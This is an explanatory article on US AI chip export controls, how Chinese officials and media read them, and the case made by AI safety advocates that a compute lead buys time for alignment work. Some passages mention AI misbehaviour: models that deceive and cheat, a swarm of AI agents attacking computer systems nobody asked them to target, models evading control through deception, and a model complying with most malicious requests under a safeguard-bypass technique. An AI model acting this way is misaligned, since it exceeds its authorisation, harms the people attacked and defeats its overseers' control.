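# Chinese readings of US chip export controls justified on AI safety grounds

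## What has the United States restricted, and who answers for China?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips that companies use to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It does this through export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, and has justified them mainly by China's military modernisation and its use of surveillance. Some Western advocates of AI safety support the chip controls on the grounds that a slower Chinese programme would give the leading developers more time to learn how to keep powerful AI under human control.

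Chinese officials, state media and many scholars call the controls containment (遏制), a policy of preventing China's rise, and see the safety and security justifications as a pretext for it. Chinese opinion varies, however, and the American rules have changed several times.

### Why AI needs special chips

An AI model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To produce even one word of an answer, a computer must do a vast number of multiplications and additions with them. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of simple operations at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which handles fewer, more complicated tasks. Graphics processors suit this work, and the American company Nvidia became the main supplier. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic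 and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, quotes an estimate that Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022.

AI chips can't use their full arithmetic speed if data reach them too slowly, so they carry high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers next to the processor. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* puts the gain in data speed at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second with conventional memory to 3.35 terabytes a second. Large models also need many chips working as one machine, so the speed of the links between chips matters. US rules have at different times restricted arithmetic speed, memory and the links between chips.

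Developers use the chips to train models and to run them. In training, they repeatedly feed a model enormous amounts of text or other data, measure its errors and adjust its weights. This can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results. Running a model, which engineers call inference, computes answers without changing the weights. One answer takes a few chips a few seconds, though a service with millions of users needs many chips. The same chip can usually do both jobs, so chip controls affect both. But anyone who has a trained model's weights can run it without paying for the training, which is why some later US rules cover weights as well as chips.

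### How the rules measure a chip

The main American yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. The formula has a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Manufacturers' published speeds already count both, so in practice TPP is the published speed multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number processed. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022 and 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers the H100 performs about half as many operations, each on numbers twice as long, and the result is nearly the same. The formula includes bit length so that a chip does not rate higher merely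 because it works with shorter numbers.

According to CSIS, the 2022 controls applied to chips that both performed at least 300 trillion operations a second and had links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. At 16 bits, 300 trillion operations a second is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia kept selling to China by making the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. The revised rule covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, is high enough. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by splitting a powerful design into smaller chips.

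TPP does not account for memory, which matters for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. The H20's TPP is about 2,370, or 15 percent of the H100's, but its memory is faster than the H100's. This makes it quite good for running a large model, though it is poor for training one.

### How a licence requirement works

An exporter first checks whether its product falls under an entry in the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of controlled goods. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created an entry for advanced AI chips (3A090) and another for computers that contain them. If the entry applies to the destination, the exporter must apply to BIS for a license. BIS decides on the application together with other government departments.

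The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy BIS has announced for the product and destination. Under a presumption of approval, an applicant can expect a licence unless officials find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant can expect a refusal unless officials find a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without a stated preference for either outcome. The 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for most applications to send the listed items to China, so CSIS described it as a legal licence requirement that worked in practice as a ban.

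BIS can therefore allow or block sales to a country without changing the list of controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy for the H200, a successor to the H100 with about the same TPP and better memory. The chip still needs a licence, but BIS now reviews applications to ship it from the United States to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must certify that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers and will not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. BIS may still refuse an application that meets these conditions.

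The rules also reach beyond American exporters. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American licence if its maker relied on US software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. Chinese writers call this long-arm jurisdiction. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also told exporters to keep seeking licences for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even when the goods go elsewhere.

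Most of the measures below are published rules, several of which took effect before the public could comment. The Commerce Department can act even faster with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular product now needs a licence. It sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD shortly before the October 2022 rule, and later used them for the H20 and two AI models.

| Date | Measure |
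|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | New chip thresholds based on TPP, and a wider range of countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking equipment, including some made abroad |
| January to May 2025 | AI diffusion rule sets up worldwide licensing of chips and a control on some model weights; the new administration announces its withdrawal in May |
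| April to July 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20; in July the government tells Nvidia that it will grant licences |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips |
| June 2026 | Order requiring licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models, lifted after 18 days |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for chips in data centres abroad that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

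The diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but it remained in the regulations until the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. Chinese comments from early 2025 therefore concern a scheme that the US government never put into practice.

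The June 2026 order was a letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer, about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented because BIS had previously advised that using software remotely was not an export. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models.

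Over four years, US controls expanded from chips shipped to China to include computing power that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. The November rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI". An executive order changed the term, but the chips are of the same kind.

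### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety from AI security. Safety is about harm from the system itself, such as an accident or a model that escapes human control, while security is about hostile people and states, who might steal model weights or use AI in war. Chinese has one ordinary word for both, *anquan* (安全), which appears in the terms for food safety (*shipin anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*). The phrase 人工智能安全 can therefore mean either AI safety or AI security.

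The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "security" or "safety", so it describes both an American official's concern about national security and a Western researcher's worry about runaway AI. When a Chinese commentator writes that Washington uses *anquan* as an excuse, the sentence alone may not show which concern the commentator means. The standard charge of "overstretching national security" (泛化国家安全) is clearer because it includes the word for "national". A writer concerned about runaway AI can also use more specific terms, such as 失控 (loss of control) or 对齐 (alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control).

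The opposite mistake is to read every Chinese document on *anquan* as a statement about runaway AI. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge whose official English version used the phrase "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, thought it showed surprising agreement with Western developers about safeguards. The China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, disagreed, citing March 2025 standards from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to which ten of the signatories had contributed. The standards list 31 safety and security risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

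That is good evidence of the regulator's priorities, but weaker evidence of what Chinese researchers mean when they write about losing control of AI, because the standards concern what public chatbots may output. A single document can use the same word for both concerns, and readers can tell which is meant only from the context.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

The Communist Party leadership has the highest authority. Ministries and state media follow the line set in speeches by Xi Jinping and in documents of the party's Central Committee or the State Council, China's cabinet. These speeches and documents seldom discuss a particular American rule.

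China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) usually gives the first official answer to a US export control, often as a spokesperson's written reply to a reporter's question. Its statements matter more because it also administers China's own export controls and can retaliate. The Foreign Ministry takes questions at its regular press briefings and tends to discuss a rule as part of wider relations with the United States. Statements from either ministry are government positions, but they are short and full of set phrases, so readers can learn more from a change in wording than from the wording itself.

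Party and state media come next. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Committee, and its commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng (钟声) give the paper's institutional view on foreign affairs. Xinhua is the state news agency. *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by *People's Daily*, is more combative, and foreign journalists quote it often, partly because it publishes so much in English. Its editorials show what the authorities permit and perhaps welcome, but do not commit the government to anything.

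Two think tanks linked to government ministries offer longer arguments. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has ties to the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-intelligence. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose work includes building up a domestic chip industry. CICIR is therefore likely to write more about American strategy, and CCID more about supply chains and substitutes for foreign chips. Their researchers may know what officials think and may hope to influence it, but an article under a researcher's own name is that researcher's view.

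University scholars have less authority but can speak more freely. They can disagree with one another over how much the controls hurt or how seriously to take Western fears about AI, though openly attacking the party's line is dangerous. Some advise the government, and many take part in unofficial talks with foreigners. They are often the best source for the reasoning behind a Chinese position, but a poor guide to the position itself.

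Chinese companies speak for different interests. Huawei makes AI chips and gains customers when Nvidia cannot sell, while Alibaba and DeepSeek develop models and want the best chips they can get. All of them depend on the state. According to the China Media Project, developers must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration before launching it to the public. They have little reason to contradict officials on a political question. Companies' disclosures about chip shortages or training costs deserve more attention than their statements about American motives.

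## Why do some AI safety advocates support chip controls?

Some AI safety advocates support chip controls mainly because they want more time for alignment research. They fear that companies will build AI systems they cannot control before anyone has worked out how to align them. A developer with rivals close behind cannot easily stop to do that work. If the United States denies China chips, they argue, Chinese developers will fall further behind, and the leading developers can slow down without losing their lead.

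Several of the best-known versions of this buying-time argument come from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so also has a commercial interest in the controls.

### What the argument depends on

The case for chip controls depends on advanced AI needing a great deal of compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argued that most past gains in AI ability came from using more compute. Developers also find better algorithms, but this takes many experiments, which need chips. The case fails if Chinese developers can make up for missing chips with cleverer methods. Scott Alexander, an American blogger who writes about AI risk, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that they can't, because new methods make little difference to the race when each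 country's advances soon reach the other.

The controls also have to slow China down, which they can do only if China can't make enough good chips or get them some other way. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, measured in TPP, and 2 percent in 2027. But Anthropic also described several ways around the controls. Smugglers bring chips into China, and Chinese companies rent them in data centres in Southeast Asia, a route that BIS restricted only in November 2026. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Anthropic says these practices have kept Chinese models close to American ones.

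The leader then needs to be far enough ahead to slow down and use some of its lead for safety work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead." Its great attraction is that nobody else has to agree to it. But Carlsmith warns that the lead may be small if everyone is racing, even if some are racing in order to have a lead to burn.

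A country's lead also differs from a company's. If one American developer is two years ahead of China but two months ahead of another American developer, its overall lead is only two months. Chip controls on China don't change the gap between American developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but he acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation, which could slow all of a country's developers together, than about agreements between countries, but he is still fairly pessimistic about regulation.

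Finally, developers have to spend the extra time on alignment, and the work has to succeed. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first called for one, because they could have learned little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of that time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

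Carlsmith has a rough way to judge whether such a delay is worthwhile. Waiting would postpone the benefits of safe and very capable AI, which might cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. He assumes that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes is 0.1 percent. Even if safe AI removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He also assumes a well-run slowdown that applies to everyone, which is much more than chip controls can deliver.

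The case for chip controls also depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites a January 2026 article by Jake Sullivan, a former US National Security Adviser, and Tal Feldman. They argued that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI progress will speed up towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or level off. A temporary shortage of chips in China could cover the whole dangerous period if superintelligence is a few years away, but if it is twenty years away, China has time to build its own chip industry and the US lead may have gone by the time anyone needs it.

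Some advocates also expect a lead to give the United States bargaining power. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China will go best while America is far ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes using the threat of throttling to get a mutual slowdown.

### How much time a compute lead buys

A simple model turns a lead in compute into a lead in time. Suppose the leader trains its largest model with R times as much compute as the follower, and both multiply their training compute by g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, when its growth has made up the whole ratio:

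g^T = R, so T = ln R / ln g

For example, if R = 10 and g = 4.5, the lead is ln 10 / ln 4.5 ≈ 2.30 / 1.50, or about 1.5 years. This result depends heavily on the growth rate, which is an assumption.

| Compute ratio R | Lead if g = 3 | Lead if g = 4.5 | Lead if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 31 | 38 months | 27 months | 18 months |

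When compute grows faster, a tenfold lead amounts to fewer months, because the follower can multiply its own compute by ten sooner. The lead therefore gets shorter as AI development speeds up, which is when safety researchers most want the time.

The ratios in the table come from Astral Codex Ten. Alexander estimated that the US had about ten times China's total computing power, and thought this gave it a lead of one to two years. In the model, that range corresponds to yearly growth of about 3.2 to 10 times.

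He was answering people who say safety rules would make America lose the race. The laws he had in mind mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. He guessed that the tests might cost a company $25 million, or about 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a leading model. People in AI companies told him that staff time and delays would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for later requirements, such as outside audits. A tenfold advantage would then fall to about 9.8-fold, which would shorten the lead by about five days if g = 4.5.

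Chip sales matter far more on these figures. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington allowed sales of a more advanced chip that officials were then discussing, the ratio would fall to about 2. In the model, a fall from 10 to 2 shortens the leader's lead by about 13 months. That figure is only a rough guide, because these ratios compare new compute in a single year, while the formula uses the ratio between the largest training runs.

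The model also shows how much a leader can slow down before China catches up. Suppose the leader is 1.5 years ahead. If it stops completely while China carries on, China draws level after 1.5 years, so the leader gains 1.5 years of extra time. If it continues at half speed, China needs three years to draw level, but the leader makes 1.5 years' worth of normal progress in that period, so it again gains 1.5 years. In general, if the leader cuts its yearly growth from g to h, China catches up after ln R / (ln g − ln h) years, and the time gained is always ln R / ln g. A partial slowdown spreads the same gain over a longer period than a full stop.

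All this assumes that the two sides use compute equally well and get nothing from each other, but the gap between their models is smaller than the gap in chips would suggest. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead. With g = 4.5, a compute ratio of only about 2 would produce a six-month lead. Smuggled and rented chips, distillation, shared research, and a Chinese decision to put a larger share of scarce chips into training could each explain part of the difference.

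Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the United States could limit the compute that companies use for research, while letting them deploy AI as before, without losing its lead. He says the country is only a few months ahead in research and development but has about nine times China's AI compute, which he considers a lead of several years and the more important of the two. His argument depends on American control of compute, so it would weaken if large numbers of American chips went to China.

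### How Anthropic's case changed

Amodei first made the case to a wide public in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released models that seemed to match American ones at a much lower cost, and many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) replied that DeepSeek-V3 was about what one should expect at that date, not a unique breakthrough. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that costs had been falling all along, and that people who had not followed the technology were misreading a cheap Chinese model. The essay called for continued export controls and was more about the balance of power than about alignment. Amodei argued that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a time.

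Anthropic made the same argument to the US Senate. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether the Chinese Communist Party could close the gap. In September 2025, Anthropic had also stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions.

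According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), Amodei already considered AI an existential risk in January 2026 but still thought slowing down was impossible, because he believed autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed.

The May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is still growing. In the other, Chinese models are only months behind, and China has put them to use faster in its economy, armed forces and police. To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic proposed stricter controls on chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on smuggling and on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and penalties for distillation. It also wanted the government to promote exports of American AI. The company cited an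 estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the restrictions. Under the model above, an 11-fold advantage corresponds to a lead of about 19 months, which is in the middle of Anthropic's range, though the paper doesn't derive the range this way.

Safety plays a limited role in the paper. Anthropic argued that in a close race, companies would release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It said a long lead would relieve that pressure. But the paper does not ask American developers to slow down, and much of it is about speeding up the use of American AI.

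In an essay that June, Amodei shifted his emphasis, warning that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks of the newest models, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after. He still wanted tighter chip controls, as part of a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and keep adversaries out of them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

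On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

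He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company with employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and the speed of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. OpenAI head Sam Altman and SpaceX head Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

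Some AI safety advocates support chip controls because they could buy time for a slowdown in AI development. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the size of the lead their companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, China could pull ahead. Amodei therefore demanded that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan, 2026). He also wanted action against smuggling and remote access. *Global Times* dismissed the plan as a Cold War tactic.

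Amodei wanted both partly because he hoped for an extra year or two, and a lead of several months would not give him that long. To get more time without an agreement with China, American companies would first need a longer lead, and chip controls are one way to get it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) described the international part of his plan as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He proposed legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

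### Time, fewer developers, or a democratic lead

Advocates of chip controls often want to gain time for alignment, limit how many developers can build dangerous systems, and keep authoritarian states from leading in AI. One policy may serve all three aims, but they sometimes conflict.

Slowing down to gain time uses up the American lead, while keeping authoritarian states behind requires preserving it. If American companies slowed down by the full amount Amodei allows, they would draw level with China, in the close race that Anthropic described in May as a danger to safety. They could slow down by less and stay somewhat ahead, but they would gain less time. Stricter chip controls would make both aims easier by enlarging the lead, though each month of it could still be used for only one of them. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead, which seems right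 only if China slows down too or the compute gap keeps widening.

Another argument for chip controls is that they could limit the number of companies developing very powerful AI. Any one of them could make a fatal mistake, so each additional developer adds to the risk. Anthropic cited evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI labs had published any results of safety evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model with a common technique for getting around safeguards, and the model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

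This is fairly good evidence about misuse by criminals or terrorists, but weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model that refuses to help a criminal might still pursue goals of its own. US controls on chips for China also limit only Chinese developers. They don't reduce the number of American developers, which include the company whose agents alarmed Amodei, so someone who mainly wanted fewer developers would want limits in the US as well. Carlsmith also warns that many schemes for restraining AI internationally would concentrate power over it in very few hands.

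Keeping authoritarian states from leading in AI is a reason for the controls that is separate from alignment. Anthropic's paper is largely about surveillance, censorship, cyberattacks and military power, which would all still be reasons for the controls if alignment turned out to be easy. Amodei combined the two concerns in September, in a passage that Bauschard quotes. He wrote that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies carefully prevent, and that even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

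The aims differ in what would change an advocate's mind. If Chinese developers became more careful than American ones, a person concerned only with alignment might want to end the controls, while one concerned with authoritarian power would not. If American companies refused to slow down however large their lead, the alignment case for controls would lose much of its force and rest only on the hope that less pressure would make those companies more careful. The case based on authoritarian power would be as strong as before.

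### Objections from people who share the fear

People who fear runaway AI can also oppose chip controls, because they think the controls intensify a race. China may respond by working harder on its own chips and models. American companies can then point to China as a reason to hurry, and each government has less cause to trust the other's promises to slow down.

Carlsmith does not oppose the controls, but his discussion of game theory explains why some people worry about this. Many people treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. He gives an example with made-up numbers. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, it adds 40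 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best to rush if the other rushes and to hold back if the other holds back. A country that assumes its rival will race may therefore bring the race about, and an opponent of chip controls can argue that they lead China to expect one. Carlsmith adds that the real situation may be worse than a stag hunt, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush whatever anyone else did. He also worries that restraint could give ground to authoritarian regimes, and he lists export controls among the ways states already enforce norms on one another.

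Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects to pursuing an overwhelming lead, because China might think its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, a research group, warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to building AI with general human abilities, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. On that view, a larger lead could give the United States more time but make that time more dangerous. He also complains that Amodei never explains how a lead in models becomes military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and engineers.

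Some people argue that America should sell China enough chips to keep the American lead modest, so that China doesn't panic and make chip independence its top priority. Alexander thinks China is determined to make its own chips anyway, and would use American ones in the meantime. This is a better reply to the worry about China's chip industry than to the worries about war or mistrust.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's January 2026 essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. He objects just as much to Amodei's conclusion that others would go ahead regardless, which he takes as a commitment to keep racing.

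## Does the US government give the same reasons as safety advocates?

The US government mostly gives different reasons. US officials have justified the chip controls by citing China's military modernisation, surveillance, the misuse of AI and the need for American leadership in technology. BIS's stated reasons for its rules have not included AI escaping human control, alignment, or extra time for safety research. But officials and safety advocates both worry that AI could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems.

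### Weapons and surveillance, 2022 to 2024

Jake Sullivan, then National Security Adviser, set out the administration's thinking in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in sensitive technologies, and that this was no longer enough. In advanced chips and other foundational technologies, it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Many safety advocates want a large lead too, but Sullivan did not suggest using any of it to slow down.

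When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the October 2022 rule a year later, it summarised the rule's purposes. It said advanced chips and supercomputers could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. AI mattered because models trained on the chips could improve the design and use of all three. BIS said China wanted such models to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The Commerce Department's 2022 announcement also mentioned faster military decision-making and human rights abuses.

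On this reasoning, Chinese AI is dangerous because it would do what the Chinese government wants, whereas people who worry about alignment fear AI that does what nobody wants. A model that perfectly obeyed its Chinese operators would ease the worry about alignment but might increase the worry about AI serving the Chinese government.

BIS also relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives it most of its powers. In it, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Under the statute, an official can therefore describe staying ahead of China in an industry as a matter of national security.

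Sullivan said that the controls were narrow. In October 2022 he described the policy as a small yard with a high fence, meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. In April 2023 he said the chip restrictions were based on straightforward national security concerns, and denied that they were the "technology blockade" Beijing complained of. BIS likewise called its approach calibrated and said it did not want to interfere unduly with trade.

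The October 2023 update kept the same purposes and tried to achieve them more effectively. When companies asked for more notice of new rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers. Another commenter wanted BIS to publish the policy justification for its existing controls on electronics and computers. BIS answered that it tries to share the background and goals of its controls with its technical advisory committees, particularly in closed sessions, so its published reasons may be incomplete.

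When the Commerce Department added controls on memory and chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it said it wanted to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change the future of warfare, and to hinder China's efforts to build its own chip industry. Like advocates of the buying-time argument, the US government openly made delay a goal. But it wanted to postpone a military threat, and it did not propose that anyone use the time for safety work.

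### The diffusion rule and "malicious actors"

The reasons given for the diffusion rule of January 2025 went beyond China's armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that better models would help malicious actors threaten American security, and cited a 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The assessment listed advanced military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data, which could supply instructions and solve problems for someone with no expertise who wanted to build a weapon cheaply.

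Safety advocates also often cite this danger, which comes from powerful AI spreading to many people and would exist even if China had no AI industry. But in every case BIS described, a person or a government chooses to do harm and uses AI to help do it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) does use the word "safety". Foreign companies and countries that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations" would get access to American models and large numbers of chips. The protections the bureau then described were mainly against theft of model weights and diversion of chips.

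Officials also wanted to influence where companies built AI and whose technology they used, and solving alignment would not achieve either aim. Sullivan said in the same announcement that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training leading models in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that the technology not move offshore and that the world's AI run "on American rails".

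BIS imposed its new control on the weights of certain "dual-use" AI models, a term that might seem to make loss of control one of the rule's concerns. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had defined a dual-use foundation model partly by the serious risks it could pose. For example, such a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or enable powerful cyberattacks. It might also evade human control through deception or obfuscation, which is what alignment researchers fear.

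Concern about models evading human control had little effect on the diffusion rule, even if one reads the executive order's definition into it. BIS listed weapons and cyberattacks among the risks, but not models that deceive their operators. It used a training threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which weights to control, and exempted open-weight models. An exporter could apply that test without checking whether a model was under human control. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, a week after the rule took effect.

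### Leadership and market share since 2025

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the diffusion rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not dispute the previous administration's statements about biological weapons or cyberattacks. On the same day, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, it warned companies that using certain Huawei chips could violate US export controls.

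The administration's reasons for controlling Nvidia's H20 changed within three months. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern dating from 2022. In July, when the government was ready to license sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

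The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also presented sales to China as good for national security in its January 2026 rule on the H200. It said it was acting to preserve the security benefits of American leadership in AI, but did not explain how selling more chips to China would do that. Lutnick's remark about dependence is one possible explanation. BIS exempted the rule from a presidential order on deregulation, saying the rule's main direct benefit was to national security.

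The conditions on H200 sales give a better idea of what officials wanted to protect. BIS meant them to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States, and that exports did not use up factory capacity that American customers needed. The first aim is much weaker than Sullivan's, because a one-month lead would meet it, and a month is of little use to someone who hopes to spend a year or two on alignment. BIS did not mention surveillance or human rights in its explanation, and it used the word "safety" once, in a general description of what testing laboratories do. The laboratories that test chips under these conditions check speed and memory.

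In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing limits through data centres in third countries, and to promote American technology for legitimate commercial uses. It added that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

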